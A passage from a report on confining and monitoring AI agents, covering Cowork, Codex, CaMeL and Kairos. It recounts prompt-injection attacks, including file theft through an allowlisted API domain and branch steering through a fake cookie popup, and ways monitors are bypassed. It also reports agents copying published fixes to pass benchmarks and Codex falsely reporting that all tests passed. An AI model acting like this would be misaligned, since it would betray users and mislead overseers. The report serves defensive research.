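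Anthropic thinks moving the loop has minimal effect on security, because the code the agent runs is still confined to the VM. But the VM now covers less of what the agent does. In local sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly from the user's computer, under a permission system in the application. These tools keep working even if the VM fails to start, so their effects don't pass through it.

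A local session therefore has a stronger checkpoint around its code than around its file and web tools. The hypervisor, the widely used software that separates a VM from its host, contains the code, while Anthropic's own application controls the tools. Anthropic's lesson from its incidents is that standard isolation software held while its custom components failed. Local connectors are a further gap. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

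In July 2026, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, because work on a laptop stopped when its owner stepped away. This is now the default. The agent loop and the code it runs share a temporary sandbox, and all traffic leaving it goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. This restores a single boundary around the agent, but the agent can still act through other routes. Anthropic's servers make connector calls from outside the sandbox, and requests for files on the user's computer go through the desktop app, which has to be open. A drawback for customers is that any local file Claude opens in such a session now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

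### A theft through an approved domain

Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Claude, because the product can't work without it. Two days after the January launch, the security firm PromptArmor published a way to steal files through that address, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

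The attack starts when the user places a document in the shared folder. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uploads them using the attacker's key. The proxy checks the destination, which is on the allowlist, and lets the request through. The files arrive in the attacker's Anthropic account.

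Every effect in this attack passed through the monitor, which applied its rule correctly before any data left. The attack succeeded because the rule checked only the data's destination, which is the same whether Cowork is consulting the model or sending files to a stranger. Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because it opens every function that anyone can reach at that domain. An operator adding an entry therefore has to consider what a hostile user with their own account could do there.

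The fix was a second proxy, inside the VM, that applies a stricter fixed rule. It inspects traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere. Only the VM can check where a request came from, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. But a proxy inside the VM is closer to the code it monitors than one outside, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

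Most allowlists don't have such a check. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data be stolen through it. GitHub hosts software but also accepts uploads from anyone with an account. It is among the approved package sources for claude.ai, so the same risk may apply there. A program can also name a permitted host while sending its traffic to a different one, a trick called domain fronting. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but then somebody has to write rules for each service and update them as the service adds functions.

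The monitor raised no alarm, but a researcher had already warned of a similar theft through the same upload function. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Johann Rehberger reported it in October 2025, before Cowork existed, and it had not been fixed by the time of PromptArmor's report.

### Hidden from the company's own security software

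Many companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR) on their employees' computers to monitor programs, files and network connections for signs of an intrusion. When companies' security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The VM's isolation stops the agent from reaching the computer, but it also hides the agent's activity from the EDR, which can observe the VM only as a single opaque process.

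Moving the agent loop out of the VM presumably restored some of this visibility, since EDR can generally record file access by ordinary processes on the computer. Cloud sessions remove it again because they run on machines the customer doesn't control. According to the current documentation, EDR can observe neither the VM nor a cloud session.

Anthropic has tried to fill the gap with its own records. In May 2026 it offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but conceded that this was not the same as live monitoring. In August it extended its Compliance API, which lets Enterprise customers' reviewers retrieve transcripts, to Cowork and Claude Code. By November, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream of events that companies can feed into their usual security tools.

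The stream is off until an administrator sets it up. By default, it records which tool Claude used, whether the call succeeded and how long it took, but not the command or the paths of the files Claude touched. Administrators can add these details for sessions started from the desktop app, but not for those started on the web or a phone. The events also come from Cowork's own software, so they don't provide the independent view that EDR would.

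More detail would help with only some attacks. As Anthropic points out, when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. An analyst watching the January attack live might have noticed an unexpected upload, but only if they knew which account the key belonged to.

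## Coding agents with the network switched off

The theft from Cowork went through a domain that the product needed. A coding agent can often do at least part of a task without connecting to any domain, and OpenAI designed its coding agent, Codex, on that basis. By default, the commands that Codex runs have no internet access, so the monitor has no destinations to judge. The main question is then how much useful work the agent can still do.

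### Setup online, work offline

Codex has a cloud version, which runs in a container on OpenAI's servers, and a local version, which runs on the developer's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, each cloud task begins with setup scripts that have full internet access so they can install the packages the project needs. The agent then starts work with the connection off. Secrets such as passwords are available during setup, but Codex removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

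Setup is largely unconfined, so a malicious package installed during it could read the secrets and send them out. The agent may also influence later setups. If a developer accepts its edit to the project's list of packages, the next setup may install whatever the agent added.

A developer can give the agent network access and limit which domains it can reach and which types of request it can send. OpenAI offers a preset allowlist of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. A separate setting allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information, and blocks methods such as POST that submit it.

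OpenAI illustrates the risk with a bug report that asks the agent to run a script. The script uses a POST request to send the project's latest commit message to an outside server. The request fails with the network off. It also fails under the preset allowlist, which doesn't include that server, and under the fetch-only setting, which blocks POST. The fetch-only setting matters most when the allowlist includes sites that accept uploads, such as github.com, which is in the preset. Secrets can still leak through the URL of a GET request, and a package server can itself be a weak point.

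OpenAI's Codex cloud agent had no internet access until June 2025. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing the option to turn it on and warning of "complex tradeoffs". Access was still off by default in September 2026, according to *智能体互联网访问*, a Chinese version of OpenAI's documentation. GitHub chose a looser default for its Copilot cloud agent, which starts behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist.

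### Codex on the developer's computer

The local version of Codex uses the operating system to confine each command and any program it starts. Commands can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, this one is on by default. Parts of the project folder are read-only, including .git, which holds the project's history, and .codex, which holds Codex's settings. This makes it harder for an agent to loosen its own limits, but it also stops sandboxed commands from making commits.

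When a command needs more access than the fixed rules allow, Codex asks the developer for approval. The developer can hand these decisions to a learned monitor, which reviews only actions that already need approval.

Building the boundary was hardest on Windows. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first version that changed settings so that common programs sent their traffic to a dead end. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. OpenAI replaced it with a separate Windows user account for offline commands and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. The new version needs an administrator's permission to install, but a program can't escape it by ignoring a setting. OpenAI rejected two stronger forms of isolation already built into Windows. One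 suited only programs whose access needs are known in advance, and the other would have prevented Codex from using the developer's own files and tools.

Even with the network off, some of the agent's activity bypasses the sandbox. Codex's web search is on by default and works while commands are offline. It normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it. Connectors to outside services also bypass the sandbox. Codex can request approval when a connector's tool is labeled as having side effects, but this check depends on the label being accurate.

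If the developer turns the network on, commands get unrestricted access unless the developer also enables a proxy with an allowlist. The proxy tries to block hostnames that point to private addresses, but OpenAI warns that an attacker may be able to change where a hostname points after the check. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, with finer rules that let a developer, for instance, hide files that typically hold passwords while leaving the rest of the project editable. The newer system also keeps network access off by default.

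OpenAI gives its own staff's agents limited network access. A policy it described in May 2026 allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Work that needs a connection

The bug-fixing agent from the start of this report would have trouble in Codex cloud, because it discovers that it needs a newer version of a library only after reading the code and running the tests, when setup is already over. The developer has to add the new version to the setup script and start again, or let the agent reach the package registry. Users describe this problem in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The remedy suggested there is to move the installation into the setup script, which works for packages the developer can name in advance.

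Setup can't help with tests that call a live service. In another thread, *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests failed because the agent's environment couldn't reach an outside service they needed. A second user got the same error despite having enabled access with an allowlist. Someone replied that programs have to be configured to use the proxy. These threads show what can go wrong but not how often.

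An offline agent also can't look up current documentation. The best evidence on this is *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 500 programming tasks with and without tools for searching and reading the web. It blocked pages from the project being repaired so that agents couldn't copy the published answer. Seven of the eight models did better with search, but the average gain across all eight was only about 1.6 points out of 100. The best average score rose from 46.1 to 48.7.

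The gain depended on the kind of task:

| Task | Average change with search, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in specialised scientific and engineering software | +3.4 |
| Fixing bugs that depend on other projects | +1.3 |
| Adapting code to a new version of a library | +1.3 |
| Writing a whole project from a specification | +0.6 |

Search made the result worse in 10 of the 32 combinations of model and task. In one case, an agent wrongly assumed that a project used a recent version of Django, a web framework. It searched for information about that version and applied a pattern that broke the older version that was installed. In another, the agent needed the source code of a weather-data service but found only a vague help page, and its fix failed.

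These figures probably understate how much agents lose by working offline. The environments had the necessary packages already installed, and the agents without search tools still had a command line, which Chen and colleagues don't report disconnecting from the network. The experiment therefore measures the value of search tools more than the value of a network connection. They also compared two prompts for Codex, whose score rose from 48.5 to 56.7 with the prompt that encouraged searching. This suggests that agents may need prompting to make good use of search.

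### A 14-point drop for Claude Opus 4.8

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, mid-2026), published by the company behind the coding tool Cursor, reports a much larger drop in performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real bugs that developers had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of tasks under ordinary conditions and 73.0% under stricter ones, a fall of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16%. The stricter conditions blocked most internet access but left package registries reachable, and they also removed the project's history, so the fall does not measure the effect of switching off the network alone.

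Most of the drop seems to reflect lost access to published answers. Jain used a model to audit 731 of Opus's attempts. The audit found that Opus had located the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

Those successes amount to about 55 of every 100 tasks. If Opus had needed the published fix for all of them, its score would have fallen by roughly 55 points. It fell by 14, so Opus could apparently solve most of them without the fix. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that the tasks rarely required outside information. This isn't conclusive, because a newer model might also make better use of legitimate documentation.

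*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found similar behaviour in other models. Of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models with network access, 312 fetched the published fix. Among scored attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The difference may partly reflect which bugs had fixes that were easy to find. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. The researchers had relied on the prompt to forbid going online, so they discarded the results and enforced the rule at the network instead.

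An agent working for a developer should often look for a published fix. If a library has a known fault, copying its maintainers' repair is quicker and probably safer than inventing another. Tests like SWE-bench Pro exaggerate this benefit because every bug in them has a published fix, while bugs in a company's private code usually don't.

It can also be hard to permit legitimate research while forbidding copying. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs, first allowed internet access and used language models as judges to detect cheating afterwards. Looking up source code made up 79–95% of the violations flagged in the three models that cheated to any meaningful extent. But the judges disagreed about whether an agent could read the code of packages that the program relied on. In one case, four judges flagged this as cheating and five did not. The researchers eventually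 blocked internet access, which they could enforce consistently but which also ruled out legitimate research.

### One tool that can do almost anything

Instead of limiting the network, a developer might limit the agent's tools. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell tested an extreme version of this in July 2026. They ran Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the usual set, a command line with tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool called execute_code, which runs Python programs and shell commands. The agents attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 bug fixes, three times with each set.

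The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper. Costs are adjusted for discounts on text that the model provider has already processed.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | +2.5 |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | +14.4% | −1.7 |
| Bug fixes | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

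None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant, and neither were the two cost changes in the middle rows. Codex saved money on bug fixes by combining several operations in one script and shortening long outputs. Claude Code had to write each edit as a program, which increased the text it produced by 40%. Much of its extra cost came from bugs it failed to fix. On bugs that all three sets usually solved, the single tool cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could also be due to chance.

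Yang and colleagues were studying cost, and they ran both agents with sandboxes and approval prompts switched off, but their result also has an implication for security. Removing nearly every tool made no measurable difference to what the agents could accomplish, because execute_code could do the same work, and presumably it could also do the same damage as the tools that were removed.

An agent with few tools can therefore still have many possible actions. The email and payments assistant can do only two kinds of thing, and each call shows what it will do. An agent with only execute_code can read a password file, install a package and contact a server in a single call. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network "available to its environment". Conversely, an agent with 50 tools that each look up one kind of public record may be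 able to do very little harm.

A monitor that checks tool calls would record one call to execute_code and the text of the program. To judge the call, it would have to work out what the program will do, and no fixed procedure can do that for every program. The program might also download and run more code that wasn't in the recorded text. With the network off, a monitor at the edge of the sandbox can refuse every connection without analyzing the program.

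Limits on tools can also be weaker than they look. Codex had no switch for disabling its file-editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told it in the prompt not to use the tool. Codex mostly complied, using the tool 4 times in the single-tool runs they audited, compared with 344 times with the usual tools. A prompt instruction is therefore good enough for a study of costs, but not for keeping out an attacker.

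In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared written rules with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Four coding agents worked with and without a 278-word file of rules. Behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. Without the gate or the rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 steps. Because of a set-up mistake, Dhuri couldn't test whether the rules alone would have prevented them. With the rules file present, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported that every test had passed when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden ones.

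## Assistants that plan before they read untrusted content

A coding agent can do part of its work with the network off, but an office assistant has to read emails, web pages and shared files that other people wrote and then act on the user's accounts. Any of that text could contain a prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which the assistant writes its whole plan as a program before it reads anything an outsider could have written. A simple monitor then checks each step as the program runs.

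The drawback is that the assistant has to decide what to do before it reads the untrusted content. The resulting drop in task success ranges from about 13 percentage points for the strongest models on one test to failure on every task in another.

### Sending Bob a document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

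The assistant uses two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the contents of the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The reader extracts the name and the address from the notes. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can change only the answer it returns. The program runs in an interpreter, which is ordinary software with no trained model in it.

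The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with eve@example.com. The operator's rules for the email tool require that the address come from the user or be in the user's contacts, and that the recipient have permission to read everything in the message.

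| Step in the program | Result | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | Text of the notes | Notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| Ask the reader for the document's name | "Q3 budget" | Notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| Ask the reader for Bob's address | eve@example.com | Notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| Fetch the document | The budget | User's drive, chosen using the notes | The user and Bob |
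| Email the document to the address | Refused | | |

The last step breaks both rules, so the interpreter refuses it or asks the user. The attacker also couldn't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the planner had finished the program before anyone opened the notes.

If the notes are genuine and Bob is in the contacts, the email goes out without a prompt. If Bob is a new client, the first rule blocks a legitimate email. The second rule stops the user from sending Bob a document that nobody has shared with him yet, which is a common reason for emailing a document. Asking the user each time brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic found in Claude Code. The CaMeL paper lists such fatigue among the design's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining the rules.

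The interpreter does well on coverage and timing because it checks every tool call and then runs the call itself. The program has no command line it could use to bypass these checks. But unlike a monitor at the edge of a machine, the interpreter works only if the agent writes its plan in the interpreter's language.

The labels are less dependable. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that the interpreter updates labels only for the lines that run. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. Retries after a failed run also go untracked, and could leak a secret one bit at a time. These gaps weaken the guarantee more than they offer a ready-made attack, because the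 planner would have to write the leaking program, and it never reads the attacker's text.

### Checking the whole program in advance

CaMeL's interpreter, like the gate on the payments assistant, checks one action at a time, so it can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. But the planner's program contains every path the assistant can take, and software can examine all of them before the program runs.

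Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool that turns the program into a diagram of states and passes it to a model checker, which searches every path for a violation. A rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated" fails if some path opens a ticket and ends without doing either. When a rule fails, the planner receives the offending path and tries to repair the program.

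One test used a safe program for a security analyst's assistant and seven versions of it, each broken in a different way. The checker caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules chosen for the test were ones that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what the method makes possible, not how often it would help. The check also confirms only that the program calls the tool that resolves the ticket, not that the call succeeds. Some rules can be checked only when the program runs, such as those that depend on who has access to a shared file at that moment.

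### 97 tasks and 629 attacks

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the prompt-injection test that Ray also used. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks include counting the day's appointments, booking a hotel and paying a bill saved in a file. Each attack hides an instruction, such as to send the attacker as much money as possible, in material the agent will read. Pairing every user task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. A later version has more attack goals and 949 cases.

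Fixed code scores each run, mainly by inspecting the final state of the accounts, because a model judge might be fooled by the same injection. The scores include the attack success rate and benign utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases.

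CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), and stopped nearly every attack. Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that were scored as successful. In one, the user had asked the assistant to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring code mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

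Three other groups have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo, including the developers of a rival defence, *SecureClaw* (2026). All of them got lower completion rates:

| Run | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as reported by Tallam and Miller | All 97 | 67% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | All 97 | 51% |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three tries each | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | All 97 | 30% |

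The runs used different models and set-ups, and a rival's developers have little reason to tune CaMeL, so the differences between rows don't mean much. The reasons for failure are more informative. CaMeL failed 48 tasks in the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues. In 22 of them, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and the rules apparently blocked the other 26. A better planner would help with the 22 but not with most of the 26.

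Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules off and on. With the rules off, it completed 67% of the tasks using one model and 71% using another. With them on, it completed 37.5% using either. The rules stopped very few attacks that the split between planner and reader had not already stopped. Five of 622 attacked runs succeeded with the rules off, and none of 588 with them on. In two-thirds of the pairings of a user task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the task never touches, so the finished program had no step the attack could use. An attacker who knew that CaMeL was in use would probably tamper with addresses and amounts instead, and the rules would then matter much more.

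Paying a bill shows why the rules prevent agents from completing so many tasks. The planner can foresee both steps, reading the file and sending the money, but the payee and amount come from the file, so a rule against paying on untrusted data blocks the payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can mark such a value as acceptable when it writes the program, before the file is read. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs under attack, both on a task where the user asks the agent to pay as a file instructs. Anyone can find these exceptions by reading the program, but a trained model decides where to put them, so fixed rules alone no longer determine which actions are allowed.

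### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo also favours advance planning. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require such a change. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks succeeded. DRIFT, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, can adjust its initial plan. It completed 30% of the tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

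A score of zero is weak evidence about ordinary office work, because the researchers selected tasks for the property that makes CaMeL fail. A planner can also prepare for surprises by writing branches, such as "if the page asks for a login, log in". Agents that work through a screen need a great many of these branches.

### Working through a screen

A typed tool is a function with named inputs, like the payments assistant's send_email, so the call shows what it will do. Many applications offer no such tools, so a computer-use agent looks at screenshots and clicks and types as a person would. A click at a given point might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen there. A planner that can't see the screen doesn't know where a button is, whether a browser is already open, or whether a cookie banner covers the page.

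In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write a program that covers these possibilities. The program first calls a vision model to describe the screen. Another model call checks the description against a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and returns yes or no. The program then follows the branch for that answer and clicks at coordinates the vision model supplies, without passing any of this information back to the planner.

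Almost every action needs a fallback of its own, so the programs become about ten times as complicated:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they help solve more tasks. Given three tries at each of 60 tasks, a small model called UI-TARS solved 35 with these programs and 11 with simpler ones.

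The tasks come from OSWorld, a test with 369 jobs in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Foerster and colleagues report that larger models retain up to 57% of their performance and that small models gain up to 19%. Both results are weaker when models get only one try.

The 57% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks that, judging by the totals, it had solved without the defence. The protected version solved 62 of them in at least one of five tries, but only 31 (28%) when given one try. The five-try score assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. In real use, the failed attempts might also have sent messages or changed files.

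The 19% is the relative rise in UI-TARS's score from 24.4% to 29.0%, with the protected version given three tries. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved automatically. Without those tasks, and with a single try, the protected version solved 15.0%, compared with about 17.7% for UI-TARS on its own. Any real gain probably comes from the planner, since two small models and Claude scored within about three points of one another when they operated the screen on the same 60 tasks. Better planners should therefore raise the scores without changes to the security design.

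### Steering a program down the wrong branch

A web page can't add actions to a finished program, but it can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement displays a fake cookie popup. The program contains a routine for closing cookie popups, as nearly every browsing program does. The vision model finds the fake popup and returns its coordinates. The program then clicks there, using only actions the planner wrote, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

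CaMeL's rules about where data came from are of little use here because they require actions with a fixed meaning, and a click has none until something interprets the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their tests without such rules and tried two other checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught the popup in a simple banner but missed it in a more elaborate one that could disguise its code. The second used an independent vision model, which struggled to block fake popups without also blocking real ones. An advertisement with subtly altered pixels got past both checks. A simple monitor could not use either check because both depend on trained models.

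The damage an attacker can do depends on what the program already contains. Cookie popups are an easy target because routines for handling them are so common and one false answer is enough. To misdirect a payment, an attacker would need a program that already makes a payment, and probably several false answers that are consistent with each other.

### Agents that instruct other agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that running CaMeL on each agent separately isn't enough. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent queries a database and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

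The instruction has no effect on the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planner treats that message as the user's request. The planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email.

The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data travels as named values that keep their labels, and the receiving planner can refer to a value by name without reading its contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with five models and 949 attacked cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channel. Older models account for most of the improvement. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so this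 test doesn't show how much CaMeL would help that model against stronger attacks.

Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points across all models and by less than one point for those two. These runs also left out CaMeL's rules about data, so they measure only the effect of planning in advance. Adding the rules would presumably reduce the completion rate further.

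CaMeL needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent does. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then read the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that processes the output before any exists, so the documentation must specify whether the tool returns a list, a table or a sentence. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the full output format to every tool's description, as the original CaMeL tests had also required, and consider this a modest one-time job. That seems right for a company's own tools. It would be harder for tools that other people maintain and change without notice, and impossible for arbitrary web pages.

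Even with this documentation, most failures came from committing to a program too early. In several cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program had no branch for this and carried on with the wrong data.

### Which tasks can be planned blind

Planning blind works when the user's request determines the steps, even if it leaves the details open. For example, "Remind everyone at tomorrow's meeting to bring their figures" means looking up the attendees and messaging each one, however many there are. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) supports this for well-defined questions about databases and documents, where planning one step at a time had no measurable advantage over making a complete plan. However, its agents could replan after a failure, which a strictly blind planner can't do freely. A blind planner can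 also include branches for events it can foresee, such as a login page or a fully booked hotel.

Planning first does not work when the untrusted content determines the steps. An assistant asked to "deal with the requests in my inbox" can't plan what to do until it has read them, and the bug-fixing agent can't know what to change until it has read the code.

A planner can get around this by writing a program that queries the reader for the next step and then carries it out. Garby and colleagues saw this happen when the task was to follow the instructions in a file. The program had a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With CaMeL's rules turned off, planted instructions took control in two runs.

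Paying bills and replying to new clients fall in between. The planner can foresee the steps, but a crucial value comes from someone the user has no established reason to trust. The user can supply the payee or approve the address, which is easy for one bill. For 200 invoices from new suppliers, the user would have to check each payee against a reliable source, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

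## Kairos: what is lost when fixed rules alone decide

When a payee's name comes from a file, CaMeL's rules block the payment immediately. Kairos, a design that Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, postpones the decision. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a learned monitor settles the rest shortly before the action becomes irreversible. When Hempel and colleagues removed the monitor and let fixed rules alone decide, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

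### One boundary for tool calls and scripts

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: the project folder, the network, and the terminal where the user gives the task and receives the answer. A program on the host computer handles every operation on the folder, and a proxy decrypts and checks network requests. The agent's tools and scripts all run inside the machine, so their effects reach the monitor in the same form. Unlike CaMeL, Kairos works without changes to the agent, including with closed-source products.

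Hempel and colleagues use the term "confinement" for the protection this boundary provides. Every effect that leaves the machine goes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, even if it is prompt-injected, makes a mistake or deliberately works against its user.

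They depend on the three channels being the only ones, the host and the monitor working correctly, and the model's supplier not helping the attacker. The threat model also excludes escape from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks that merely stop the agent from working, and harm done by the agent's text alone.

The assumption about the model's supplier is less safe than it looks, because Kairos logs traffic to that company but doesn't block it. The theft from Cowork used this kind of traffic without any help from Anthropic. Kairos as described would allow the same upload unless the operator added an account check like the one Anthropic added. Running the model inside the virtual machine would also close this route.

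### Release, refuse or defer

Confinement gives the monitor the chance to decide on every effect, but doesn't ensure that it decides correctly. Hempel and colleagues call that second property authorization. The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos then applies three tests to each effect:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, such as deleting a repository's history, Kairos refuses it.
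2. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, must come from a trusted source. The body of an email need not, because a summary of someone's message naturally contains that person's words.
3. The destination must be cleared to receive the data.

Kairos releases an effect that passes all three and defers one that fails the second or third. For example, it releases a request that carries public data to an address in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

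Deferring works differently for different effects:

| Deferred effect | What happens until the decision |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Kairos changes a copy that only the agent sees |
| Submitting data over the network | The proxy holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching data over the network | The agent waits, because it needs the real reply |

In the first two cases, the agent keeps working and Kairos holds its later effects in the same batch. If the judge approves, Kairos applies the batch. If not, it discards the batch and tells the agent what didn't happen. It can't remove the discarded steps from the agent's context, so they may still confuse the agent. The prototype can keep only one batch open, so another doubtful effect forces a decision on the first.

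This is a practical version of holding back actions, which Ligatti and colleagues studied. *Cordon* (2026) also separates local changes, which software can roll back, from external effects, which must wait for approval. But according to Hempel and colleagues, earlier systems of this kind work at the level of tool calls and miss effects produced in other ways.

### A hook from a setup guide

Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent follows a guide that an attacker wrote. The guide recommends a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a change to the project. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, for instance to check formatting.

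The agent writes the hook using text from an untrusted guide, so the policy can't confirm that the hook is safe, and Kairos puts it in the agent's copy of the folder. The agent then records a change, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine. The hook tries to send Alice's secret key to the attacker, and a rule blocks the request. The judge uses that attempt as evidence and discards the hook before it reaches Alice's real folder.

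If a monitor had to decide as soon as the agent wrote the hook, refusing it would break legitimate setups, while releasing it would leave a planted script that could later run on Alice's own computer. Codex's sandbox in effect refuses such hooks by making the .git folder, where they are normally stored, read-only.

Waiting helps only if the attack becomes visible in time. If the hook did nothing until the following month, the judge could assess it only by its text and origin.

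### Tracing values by matching text

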